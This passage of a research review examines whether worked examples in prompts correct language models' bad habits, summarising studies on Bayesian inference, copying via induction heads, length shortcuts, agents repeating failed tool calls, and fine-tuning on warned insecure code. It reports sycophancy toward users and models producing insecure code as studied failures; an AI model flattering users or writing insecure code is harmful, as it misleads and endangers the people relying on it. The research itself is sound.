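They conclude that strong models largely ignore worked solutions in mathematics. In most settings, accuracy hardly changed even when they replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX". But one of their results shows that examples can change which problems a model gets wrong while barely changing its accuracy. On 1,319 school problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 92 wrong only without examples and 91 wrong only with eight examples, so the outcome changed on 183 problems. Stable accuracy is therefore poor evidence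 that an example had no effect on a habit a developer is trying to change.

In newer models, the effect of examples depends heavily on the task. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's scores at sorting texts by 1–3%, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained over 10%. In *PhysFieldBench* (2026), two examples helped Gemini 3 Flash on six kinds of physics question and hurt it on eight. Strong models can still gain a lot, however. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Terra on a puzzle about positions in a network of words, and the model's accuracy passed 80% with 32 examples.

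That study tested GPT-6.1-Terra with its reasoning switched off, and examples may help less when a model already works through the problem. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) asked models to judge how hard texts are to read. Adding one example per difficulty level raised the correlation between the models' ranking and the correct one by 0.080 when the models answered directly, but by only 0.016 when they used their built-in reasoning.

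The test closest to the subject of bias is in *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), which measured whether models can spot passages in news articles that might bias a reader, such as one that cites an expert's credentials in place of evidence. It did not measure the models' own bias. The examples were complete articles in which trained annotators had marked these passages and named the bias each might trigger.

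The table shows F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms and run from 0 to 1. "Naming" means saying which of nine biases an article might trigger, and "locating" means finding the passages that might trigger them.

| | Naming: no examples | 3 examples | 10 examples | Locating: no examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
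| GPT-5.6 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Every model improved, so complete examples can help strong models from 2026. Most models needed ten examples. With three, only Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4, which had the lowest starting scores, had statistically significant gains in naming biases.

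Even with ten examples, the models systematically overreported wording likely to trigger negativity bias. On average, they marked it in 39 of the 50 articles, compared with 23 in the annotators' final labels. Many of the passages they wrongly marked contained a negative word but did not meet the annotators' other conditions. The prompt gave only a one-line definition of each bias, whereas the annotators had a detailed codebook, so the examples may have helped partly by filling gaps that a longer written rule might also have filled.

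### What separates help from harm?

Two studies directly tested whether examples work better when they show the opposite of the bad habit, and their results conflict. Sivakumar and colleagues found less bias with examples that went against stereotypes than with examples that fitted them. But in Chen and colleagues' study, examples of contradicting a user worked less well on average than examples of agreeing with one.

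Gupta and colleagues compared relevant trajectories with random ones and found good experimental evidence that relevance helps in agents' tasks. None of the studies here compares relevant corrective examples with random ones. Relevance can't be enough, since Salimian and colleagues' seven refusals closely resembled the test questions and still made two models worse.

Several studies varied the number of examples, and no single number worked best in all of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which evaluates models used as judges, tried up to 15 and found that little usually changed beyond three to five. Fettach and De Bie's models mostly needed ten examples, while Chen and colleagues' correcting examples did worse on average with eight than with three. Adding examples may also help less when they are long. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, adding examples steadily worsened the ranking on the collection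 with the longest documents and improved it on the one with the shortest.

There is less evidence that variety helps. Gupta and colleagues compared choosing the two trajectories most similar to the task with choosing two that together covered its steps. The second method raised robustness from 50.0% to 53.6% and reliability by about 2 points. Guo and colleagues' method of choosing relevant and varied examples also did well on accuracy and gender bias, but it changed relevance and variety at once, so the effect of variety can't be isolated.

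The choice of model clearly matters, but we can only infer why, because models differ in size, training and much else. Weaker models gained most in mathematics, text sorting and the news test, perhaps because the examples supplied something they lacked. In the default version of the basket game, the stronger models ended up closest to people, which may be because copying how people search takes more skill than copying the format of an answer.

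The content of the examples may also matter. Chen and colleagues' examples included step-by-step reasoning and mostly helped, while Salimian and colleagues' contained only stock refusals and mostly did harm. The two studies also examined different biases with different tests, so this comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would compare the same model's bias when the same corrective examples appear with and without their reasoning.

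## Why would a model copy an example instead of learning its lesson?

A worked example leaves the model to infer the lesson, and many lessons fit the same example. The developer of the lenient reviewer wants the rejection of the web-filtering proposal to teach the model to reject plans whose comparison cannot isolate the claimed cause. But the model could just as well infer that it should reject proposals about language models, reject proposals that use four benchmarks, or reject everything. It could also infer a lesson about writing, and open every review with two compliments. Philosophers call this problem *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits several hypotheses without settling which is right.

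A second example can rule some of these out. Suppose the developer adds one in which the same proposal gives both models equal training and is approved. The subject and the benchmarks are now the same in both examples, so they can't explain the different verdicts. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested how much this kind of information matters. Models with 30 billion and 235 billion weights received two, four or eight examples, drawn either from a pool that fitted several rules or from a pool that pointed to one. The prompts were otherwise alike. The models were consistently more accurate with the examples that pointed to one rule, and the gap generally grew with more examples.

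### What the model already prefers

If the examples fit more than one rule, the model's existing preferences determine which rule it follows. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) showed this with GPT-3 in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They gave it 16 labelled reviews, in which every "1" was a positive film review and every "0" was a negative restaurant review. The labels could therefore stand for the writer's opinion or for the subject. They then tested the model on positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews, where the two rules give opposite labels. GPT-3 labelled the reviews by opinion 92.4% of the time. The examples supported both rules equally, so the preference must have come from the model.

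That preference was easy to reverse, since a one-line instruction to classify by topic made GPT-3 do so 98.9% of the time. Others were much harder to reverse. In another test, the labels fitted two rules about pairs of sentences, one based on whether the first sentence implied the second and the other on whether the second contained a negation such as "not". A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions used the negation rule 34.7% of the time. Si and colleagues then replaced eight of the 16 examples with ones that fitted the negation rule but contradicted the rule the model preferred, and the figure rose only to 35.4%.

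These models are several years old, but the result is directly relevant to habits. A habit is a strong existing preference, so it is hard to correct with examples.

An unrelated example can also change how a model reads a question. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, describes an ambiguous Russian question about how long crows' eggs take to hatch. With no examples, the model answered with the number of eggs. With one example, which asked what year Pushkin was born, it answered with the breeding season. With two short examples, it gave the hatching time. This is a single case, but it shows that an example can affect a model's answer through something other than the lesson it teaches.

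Correct answers also don't prove that a model has inferred the right rule. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) discusses earlier work in which models answered new items correctly without recovering the general rule. It also warns that a model may name the wrong rule because several rules fit the examples, in which case the error is weak evidence of poor ability.

### How a correct example can strengthen a habit

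Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offer a way to calculate which rule wins. They start from the fact that a model trained to predict text has to work out what kind of document it is reading. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On Xie and colleagues' account, it does so because the text resembles biographies that mention nationality. With a list of separate rules, their formula is

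P(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σₕ P(*y* | *x*, *h*) P(*h* | *D*).

Here *D* is the set of examples in the prompt, *x* is the new input and *y* is a possible answer. Each *h* is a rule the model might follow, which Xie and colleagues call a latent concept. P(*y* | *x*, *h*) is the probability of the answer if the model follows that rule, and P(*h* | *D*) is the probability of the rule given the examples. Σₕ means summing over all the rules. The probability of the answer is therefore an average across the rules, with more probable rules given more weight.

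By Bayes' theorem, each rule's weight P(*h* | *D*) is proportional to P(*D* | *h*) × P(*h*). P(*h*) is the *prior*, or how probable the rule was before the model saw any examples. P(*D* | *h*) is how probable the whole text of the examples would be if the rule held. In the rejecting review, the two compliments therefore count as evidence along with the verdict, and compliments are more common in lenient reviews than in strict ones.

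Suppose the lenient reviewer can follow only two rules, the habit of leniency and the correction. The numbers that follow are invented. Before any example, the odds of habit to correction are 4 to 1, which makes the habit 80% probable. The example's verdict, "reject", is 10 times as probable under the correction as under the habit. But the example also has 20 surface features, such as its compliments, its polite tone and its length, and each is 1.2 times as probable under the habit. If they are independent, their combined factor is 1.2²⁰, or about 38. The final odds are

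4 × (1/10) × 38 ≈ 15 to 1,

which makes the habit about 94% probable.

An idealised written rule would give the model the same evidence as the verdict, without the example's surface features. The odds would then be 4 × (1/10), or 0.4 to 1, and the habit's probability would fall to about 29%. The last column of the table converts these probabilities into approval rates for flawed proposals, assuming that the model approves 90% of them when it follows the habit and 20% when it follows the correction.

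| Prompt | Odds of habit to correction | Probability of habit | Flawed proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4 : 1 | 80% | 76% |
| Idealised rule | 0.4 : 1 | 29% | 40% |
| Whole example | 15 : 1 | 94% | 86% |

A correct example can therefore strengthen the habit, even though its verdict is strong evidence against the habit, because its many surface features each add weak evidence for it. With these numbers, the example would still help slightly with 12 such features but would do harm with 13.

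Treating the features as independent exaggerates the effect. Reviews that open with compliments also tend to be polite throughout, so the second feature adds little to the first. If the 20 features amounted to only five independent clues, their combined factor would be about 2.5 and the habit's probability would fall to about 50%. The example would then help, though less than the rule. A blunt, critical example could have surface features that favour the correction. The wording of a real rule may also favour either the habit or the correction.

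### How far the Bayesian account holds

Xie and colleagues are more optimistic about long examples. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model given enough examples eventually makes the best possible predictions for the intended concept. Longer examples help it do so. The main condition is that the information each example gives about the concept outweighs the confusion caused by stringing unrelated examples together. This confusion arises because ordinary text rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

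The proof and the reviewer calculation give different results because they rest on different assumptions about an example's wording. In the proof, the intended concept generates all of an example's text, so on average every extra word is evidence for that concept. The rejecting review breaks this assumption because most of its text is typical of lenient reviews. The proof also assumes that the concept appeared in training and that the model has learned the patterns of its training text exactly.

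Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small models trained on artificial text generated from five hidden concepts. Accuracy rose with more examples and with longer ones. When they generated the training text from a single concept, examples no longer helped. Examples also failed to teach concepts absent from the training text. In one setting, the models were less accurate with a few examples than with none, and recovered only with more. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unnatural structure interfered with the models' predictions at first.

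These experiments changed the training text, so they give causal evidence that its hidden structure matters, but only for small models and an artificial language. The evidence for large models is less direct. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to them, and *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) compares two of them with an exact Bayesian calculation. In the 2026 study, the models had to use examples to work out a hidden rule for sorting messages, and sometimes they also got a written note about the rule.

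With reasoning switched on, the models came close to the Bayesian calculation. The number of examples each note was worth to them was within two of the calculated number in every condition but one. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol learned slowly from examples. With a specific note and two examples, its prediction error was 0.130, compared with 0.027 for the Bayesian calculation. The formula therefore describes what a model could infer from a prompt better than what it will infer when it answers directly.

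### Repeating what came before

A model can also repeat part of an example without inferring any rule. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which contain many components called attention heads. These let the model use earlier parts of the text when it predicts the next piece. Some of them, known as *induction heads*, find an earlier place where the current text also appeared and raise the probability of whatever came next there. If the prompt contains "Verdict: reject", such a head makes "reject" more probable the next time the model reaches "Verdict:", regardless of the new proposal's quality.

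The lenient reviewer would become stricter, perhaps far too strict, if it copied the example's verdict. It could become more lenient if it copied the compliments, because reviews that begin with praise more often end in approval. Through the same copying, an agent could repeat a failed tool call.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) includes a simple task in which copying is usually right. Each item has three symbols, and the answer is normally the last one. But if the last symbol repeats the first, the answer is the middle one. A model that has learned only to copy the last symbol gets all the ordinary items right and all the exceptions wrong. If exceptions are rare, its overall accuracy will still be high.

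In most tests, a model gets the same answer whether it copies an example or follows the rule. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test where the answers differ. Each prompt defines a tiny invented language. In one of them, "big" adds the ending "-or" to a word, "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". The prompt shows that "big one zud" is "zud-or-um", and the model must then work out "big many wug". A model that applies the definitions will answer "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the ending from the most similar example will answer "wug-or-um". The words and endings change in every prompt, so the model cannot rely on memory.

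Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities that 17 models gave to these two answers. Six models gave the copy at least 70% of the combined probability, and eight gave it at most 30%. The other three were in between. The table shows figures for six of the 17 models, in per cent.

| Model | Copy's share of the probability | Correct answer ranked first of four | Correct answer written unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
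| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 86 | 1 | 0 |
| Pythia 12B | 80 | 7 | 3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 58 | 11 | 1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 21 | 69 | 30 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 9 | 86 | 43 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0 | 100 | 93 |

Pythia 12B preferred the copy and the much smaller Qwen 3 1.7B preferred the correct answer, so size does not explain the differences. Five of the six models that preferred the copy belong to the older Pythia family. Models that preferred the copy did not always write it. Pythia 12B wrote the copied answer 47% of the time, but Qwen 2.5 0.5B did so only 7% of the time and usually gave a word with one ending instead of two.

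Yang and colleagues then intervened inside the models to find which part of the prompt caused the preference. In Pythia 2.8B, they blocked the connection from the copied ending to the position where the model writes its answer. This changed the model's preference from about 8 to 1 for the copy to about 13 to 1 for the correct answer. In Qwen 3 8B, blocking the word that named the requested form ("many" in the example above) reversed a very strong preference for the correct answer. Deleting the most similar example from the prompt also made Pythia 2.8B prefer the correct answer, while deleting unrelated lines had little effect.

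These causal tests show that the copied ending was responsible for the preference. But reducing copying did not teach a model to produce the right answer. Yang and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty that almost eliminated attention to the copied ending in ten selected heads, but the model still never wrote the correct form. It learned to do so only when trained on documents that required it to use definitions to answer questions. If the lenient reviewer can't recognise a flawed comparison, preventing it from copying compliments won't help it find one.

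### Removing the neurons behind copying

In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) tried to reduce copying by switching off individual neurons, the simple units that make up much of a network. They count a wrong answer as a copying error if it matches the answer in one of the examples. In their main illustration, the model has to count vowels. The prompt pairs "New York" with 2 and "Lyon" with 1, then asks about "Florida". The right answer is 3, so a model that answers 2 or 1 has made a copying error.

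To find the neurons responsible, Ali and colleagues collected prompts on which a model made such errors. For each neuron, they estimated how much its activity shifted probability from the right answer to the copied ones. They then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero, between 1% and 10% of those in one layer. They chose the neurons using only the vowel task and tested the altered models on other tasks.

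The gains were largest when the prompt contained a single example. On a task that asked for capital letters, OPT-350M's accuracy rose from 24% to 51%, while removing the same number of neurons at random left it at 23%. GPT-2 Small rose from 24% to 53%, compared with 34% for random removal. With four examples the gains mostly shrank, and GPT-2 Small already scored 100% with no neurons removed. Copying errors also fell in the three models for which Ali and colleagues counted them.

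The comparison with random removal tests whether those neurons cause lower accuracy. The evidence that they cause copying is weaker on some tasks. If a task has only two labels and the examples include both, every wrong answer counts as a copying error, whatever caused it. Ali and colleagues also found gains on sentiment classification with Llama 2 and Llama 3, but better accuracy there doesn't show that the models copied less. Most of the other models in the study are small and old.

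### Learning the length instead

Sometimes a model learns a real but wrong pattern from the examples. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, created such a pattern on purpose. They took seven datasets with two classes each, such as sentence pairs that do or don't have the same meaning, and chose the shortest examples of one class and the longest of the other for the prompt. Every label was correct, but length predicted the label just as well as meaning did.

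Five models with 2.7 billion to 8 billion weights picked up the pattern and became less accurate on test items whose length did not match that of the examples in their class. The bias generally appeared once the prompt contained about eight examples and usually grew as Schoch and Ji added more. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words between the classes was enough to cause the bias. Larger models were not consistently more or less affected.

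A developer could easily create this problem by accident. Rejections often need more explanation than approvals, so a set of good examples might teach the lenient reviewer to associate long proposals or long reviews with rejection. Length is one of many possible shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of earlier studies, lists others, including particular words, writing style and the position of the answer. It cites several studies in which larger models relied on shortcuts more than smaller ones.

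Schoch and Ji also used examples to undo a length bias. They first gave Llama 3 8B the bias by fine-tuning it on 200 examples in which length predicted the label. They then put 16 examples in its prompt. Randomly chosen examples, in which length was no longer a reliable clue, largely removed the bias. Examples with the opposite pattern reversed it.

This resembles the overshoot in Raj and colleagues' study, where adding an example made models favour less stereotyped sentences too strongly. Examples that push against a bias can replace it with a new one, and examples without the misleading pattern may be safer. Schoch and Ji changed which examples the model saw, so their experiments show that the choice of examples caused the length bias. They did not look inside the models, so it is unknown whether attention heads or neurons of the kinds described above were involved.

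### One bad example among eight

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found that a single bad example can override several good ones, even though agreement among most of the examples should leave less doubt about the intended rule. They tested four models with up to 8 billion weights. In one task, the models had to work out which arithmetic operation linked the numbers in the examples, and in another they had to learn the meanings of invented words. The models could only guess without examples but did well with correct ones.

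Jiao and colleagues then changed the answer in one example to fit a different rule, such as multiplication instead of addition. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points, and by up to 58 points in the arithmetic task. It still fell when seven of the eight examples were correct. In the arithmetic task, when the bad example made a model switch from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the bad example's rule 81% of the time for Qwen 3 4B and 71% for Llama 3.2 3B.

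One bad example among eight would hardly affect an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Suppose two rules are equally likely, and one example in ten follows the wrong one. Each example then favours the rule it fits by 9 to 1. Seven examples against one leave a net advantage of six examples, so the odds in favour of the majority's rule are 9⁶, or more than 500,000 to 1. The models clearly do not weigh examples this way. The damage also depended on where the bad example appeared in the prompt, although the order carried no information about the rule.

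To see what went wrong, Jiao and colleagues looked for signs of each rule inside the models and found both in the early and middle layers. The models' answers took shape only in the late layers, where the bad example's rule could still determine the result. This evidence is correlational, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use.

Jiao and colleagues therefore also switched off selected attention heads. Some of these heads, mostly in earlier layers, focused heavily on certain positions and reacted strongly when the example there was bad. Others, mostly in later layers, shifted their support from the correct rule to the bad one. Switching off a few heads of either kind usually improved accuracy, while switching off random heads reduced it. This suggests that the selected heads contribute to the errors, but their effect may be small. The largest improvement was about 11%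 of the model's existing accuracy, and Qwen 3 4B never improved by more than 2%.

Adding examples without checking each one is risky. If a developer gives the lenient reviewer eight example reviews and one of them approves a flawed proposal, the other seven may not cancel out its effect.

### Do these explanations fit the bias results?

These causal tests used invented words, arithmetic and simple classification, where the right answer is clear and researchers can control what the examples contain. None of them measured leniency, sycophancy or social stereotyping. Their relevance to those habits depends on whether the same processes operate there, and some results reported earlier suggest that the answer varies.

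Salimian and colleagues' seven example refusals made two Llama models refuse less often. Simple copying can't explain this, because a model that copied the replies would have refused more. The Bayesian account fits better. The refusals were only a few words long, so most of the text in the examples was questions inviting a biased comparison, and text full of such questions may be typical of places where people answer them. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a developer could do so by keeping the seven refusals and replacing the questions with harmless ones that a model should decline for some other reason. If the biased questions caused the drop in refusals, the drop should disappear.

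Copying is more plausible for the judge in Ahmad and colleagues' study, which accepted more answers when most of its examples were acceptances. But a Bayesian reasoner might do the same if it took the examples as evidence of how often answers are acceptable, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. It would help to vary how often each verdict appears in the examples while telling the model the true acceptance rate, since the model would then not need the examples to estimate that rate.

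Chen and colleagues found that agreeing examples reduced sycophancy more, on average, than correcting ones, which neither account easily explains. Copying the visible pattern would have made the model agree more, and a Bayesian reasoner should have learned more from the correcting examples, since only they rule out always agreeing.

Researchers could apply Yang and colleagues' method to the lenient reviewer. They could block the model's access to the compliments in the rejecting review, then to the criticism, and then to the verdict, and measure how its approval rates for flawed and sound proposals change each time. If blocking the compliments made the model reject more flawed proposals without rejecting more sound ones, surface form would help cause leniency too.

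## Does showing a model its mistakes help it avoid them?

A correct example shows a model what to do, but the model must infer what to stop doing. A developer might therefore show the lenient reviewer one of its own wrong approvals, labeled as a mistake, to specify exactly what it must not repeat.

Many agent systems automatically show the model its mistakes. When an action fails, the *harness* (the software that runs the model and assembles its prompts) usually adds the failed action and the error message to the prompt, then has the model continue. This is meant to get the model to try something else, but it also gives the model the full text of the mistake, which it can copy.

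### Repeating a call that just failed

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured which effect is stronger in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. The models worked in a simulated office, where they could look up contacts, write files and schedule events by issuing short commands called tool calls. Gumaan broke correct calls in fixed ways, such as misspelling the tool's name or leaving out a required detail, so that every model was tested on the same kinds of failure.

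The measure compares how probable the failed call is before and after the harness records it. If *C* is the prompt before the attempt, *a* is the failed call and *o* is the error message, the "corrective gain" is

G = log P(*a* | *C*) − log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*).

A positive G means the record makes the model less likely to repeat the call, which is the purpose of keeping it. G is measured in nats, and one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

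G was negative for all six models, with an average of −17.4 nats. Averaged over the length of the call, this means each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as probable. Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the probability among these four rose from 6% to 54%. The correct call also became more probable, because it shares most of its text with the failed one, but by much less.

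To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the call had been recorded. The failed call was still 14.5 nats more probable than before the attempt. Restoring the error message added another 2.8 nats, perhaps because it named the tool and its inputs again. The text of the call therefore accounted for 83% of the increase. In a second test, three of the models repaired Python programs. There the error message made repetition a little less likely, but the program's own text had a far larger effect in the opposite direction.

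If the text of the failed call makes the model repeat it, removing the call should reduce repetition a lot, while rewriting the message should have little effect. Gumaan tested this on two of the models. The table shows how each change to the standard record affected the log-probability of repeating the failed call.

| Change to the record | Effect on repetition (nats) |
|---|---|
| Shorter error message | −0.3 |
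| Longer error message with a hint | −0.2 |
| Error message that quotes the failed call | +0.7 |
| Added instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.1 |
| Same call fails twice | +3.3 |
| Same call fails three times | +4.0 |
| Description of the failure in place of the call | −16.4 |
| Bare note that attempt 1 failed, in place of the call | −18.6 |

The shorter message, the longer message and the instruction had no clear effect. Removing the failed call had a very large effect, and the bare note worked at least as well as the description, so the benefit came from the call's absence. But this did not make the models avoid the call. The standard record had raised the call's log-probability by about 19 nats in these two models, and even the bare note only returned it to roughly its starting level. In program repair, by contrast, replacing the failed program with a description made the models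 less likely to write that program than they had been before the attempt.

### What happens when the agent makes its own mistakes

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, attempt 24 office tasks by itself. It used greedy decoding, so it always chose the most probable next token. A run counts as a loop if the agent used all six steps and repeated an action. All figures are percentages.

| After a failed call, the harness... | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop |
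|---|---|---|---|
| keeps the call and the error | 42 | 31 | 29 |
| keeps both and adds an instruction not to repeat | 58 | 24 | 17 |
| describes the failure instead | 33 | 16 | 8 |
| deletes the failed step | 33 | 80 | 67 |
| keeps both but blocks the exact call | 42 | 8 | 12 |
| describes the failure and blocks the exact call | 33 | 7 | 4 |

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) recommends deleting the failed step, on the grounds that failed attempts contaminate later ones. Here, deletion led to the most repetition, because it restores the prompt that produced the mistake and greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same prompt. An agent that chooses its words with some randomness would not be bound to repeat the mistake, so the result shows a problem with greedy decoding more than it refutes the advice.

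Blocking the exact call nearly ended the repetition but didn't help the model solve more tasks. In one run, the model had made the same faulty call five times while trying to save a number to a file. With that call blocked, it kept the faulty part and added pieces of the error message to the end.

With the instruction not to repeat, by contrast, the agent solved four more of the 24 tasks, but the drop in repetition could easily be due to chance. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for the extra successes. This model also had a problem besides repetition, since 18% of its actions were ordinary prose where the harness expected a call.

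### A score next to each attempt

A plain score might be easier to learn from than an error message, which is often technical. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave models their own earlier attempts at a task, each with a reward, a number showing how well the attempt went. Some researchers call this *in-context reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes a model's weights to make well-rewarded actions more probable and badly rewarded ones less so. If rewards in a prompt worked the same way, false rewards should ruin the model's performance.

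Qwen 3.5 9B did better when its past attempts accumulated in the prompt than when it worked without them. It was tested on 40 tasks from each of three test sets, two of programming problems and one of simulated science experiments. The improvement was about the same whether the attempts were shown with true rewards, random rewards or none. Flipping the rewards, so that the worst attempts had the best scores, slightly lowered performance on the programming problems. Results varied a lot between tasks, so true rewards may still have a small benefit.

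Kwon and colleagues also gave six models a fixed set of five attempts per task. The models did better with the attempts than without them in 147 of 360 cases. True rewards led to better results than both random and flipped rewards in only 14 of those 147 cases, counting ties as not better.

Another experiment helps explain this. Kwon and colleagues put ten attempts at a programming problem in Qwen's prompt and counted how often its new programs matched one of those attempts. The figures are percentages of the new programs.

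| Prompt | Match any of the ten | Match the worst one |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 16.3 | 0.7 |
| Attempts without rewards | 34.3 | 3.1 |
| Attempts with true rewards | 30.5 | 2.5 |
| Attempts with every reward set to zero | about 27 | 2.3 |
| True rewards and an instruction not to imitate failures | about 30 | 2.4 |
| A written reflection instead of the attempts | about 12 | 0.5 |

Showing the model the worst attempt raised copying of that attempt from 0.7% to 3.1%. Labeling it with its true, low reward reduced copying to 2.5%. The label offset only a small part of the increase, so a failed attempt gives the model a weak signal to avoid it. Even when told that all ten attempts had failed, the model copied far more than it did with no attempts in the prompt.

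An attempt's position in the list mattered more than its reward. Moving the best attempt to the end raised the share of programs that matched it from 3.0% to at least 13%. The wording of the label may also matter. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with words such as "failure" and "success" in the science experiments, flipping the words did more harm than flipping the numbers had, so the model presumably relied more on the words.

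### Errors that come back as advice

Describing a failure instead of showing it reduced copying in both studies. But the description can be wrong, and an agent that saves it will use it again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, examined agents that carry a memory from one task to the next. If an agent draws a bad rule from one task and follows it in the next, the record of the second task contains the bad actions. The agent may then draw the same rule from that record, even if someone has deleted the original rule. Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*.

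Their evidence for this cycle is only correlational. They flagged a stored rule if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it did not. In most of the six settings they checked, new rules were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points, if they came from tasks that had used a flagged rule. But the agent may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, which would produce the same pattern even if no errors passed from one rule to the next.

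There is better evidence that storing the agent's advice does harm. Wang and colleagues had agents write new guidance for each task from records of earlier tasks, then either discard the guidance or save it for later. With Llama 4 Scout, agents completed 54.7% of simulated household tasks when they discarded the guidance and 26.7% when they saved it. The gap was much smaller with Qwen3-Coder-Next, at 96.0% and 92.7%. Both models also did better on an online shopping test when the agents discarded the guidance.

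Wrong rules don't always lower an agent's performance immediately. In a separate test on 30 tasks in simulated apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% with no stored rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The difference between having no rules and having wrong ones was one task.

Wang and colleagues' agents could write three kinds of guidance. In *imitation* mode, they extract useful actions from successful attempts, and in *strategic* mode, they turn successes into a broader plan. In *corrective* mode, they read failed attempts, along with a success for contrast if available, and write warnings. For example, an agent that had tried to heat a tomato without picking it up might get the rule not to heat an object it isn't holding.

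When Qwen3-Coder-Next had to use one mode for every task, the strategic mode did best on the household tasks, the imitation mode did best on shopping, and the corrective mode did best on neither. A selector that chose a mode for each task based on what had worked on similar tasks did better than any single mode. Across the models and tests, it chose the corrective mode for 14% to 29% of tasks, so warnings may be useful in some cases, although the selector was also built to try every mode occasionally.

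Showing a model its mistakes worked better in older research. In *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?* (2024), a model solved a problem and then checked its reasoning for the kinds of error it typically made. This improved accuracy in most tests, especially in arithmetic, but required two to three times as many model calls. Timing may explain the difference from newer results, since a model can check an existing answer against past errors but can copy those errors if it sees them before answering. Raj and colleagues' worked example also did no clear harm when models used it to revise an existing answer.

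### Does training escape the problem?

Training could in principle teach a model what a warning means through repetition. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on insecure code. The code came with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" in one version of the training data and without comment in another. Enkhbayar then asked the model for ordinary functions, such as database queries and logins, and counted how often it wrote insecure code.

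| Training data | Insecure outputs (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7 |
| Insecure code without warnings | 83.3 |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7 |
| Descriptions of security flaws, without code | 33.3 |
| Passing mentions of such flaws in fiction or news | 23.3 |
| Secure code only | 10.0 |

The model trained on warnings also wrote the warning text in every output. We should expect this from supervised fine-tuning, because the target text contained a warning followed by insecure code and nothing in the training penalised the code, so the model learned to write both.

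The samples are probably too small to show that warnings are useless. All six rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. If so, 76.7% and 83.3% differ by only two outputs, and a modest protective effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The comparison with the untrained model is much clearer.

Enkhbayar also examined the internal activity of another small model, Gemma 2 2B, and found a pattern that was equally strong when the model wrote insecure code with and without a warning. Enkhbayar concludes that the model fails to separate describing a flaw from committing one. But both kinds of output contained insecure code, so some shared activity is unsurprising.

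Training on mistakes can work if the mistake is in the input and the target is a correct answer. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for answering correctly when questions came with wrong answers. They tested Gemma 2 2B on conversations in which it appeared to have given the same wrong answer three times. On a test about people's beliefs and intentions, it scored 29.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 69.5% after training with the added wrong answers.

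On a set of hard science questions, the same training raised Gemma's score from 4.0% to 33.8%. Each question has four options, so a model that ruled out the answer already in the conversation and guessed among the other three would score about 33%. Gemma may have learned little more than that, and ruling out the earlier answer would make it wrong whenever that answer was right.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did find such a drawback in *Contextual Drag*. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to check a draft solution, reuse it if it was correct and start again if it was wrong. On hard problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, the model's accuracy after seeing a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the original model's 51.9% with no draft. The fine-tuned model also became worse at using correct drafts.

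Flawed proposals are therefore safe training inputs for the lenient reviewer, as long as the targets are good reviews and not lenient ones labelled as mistakes.

### Would a larger model heed the warning?

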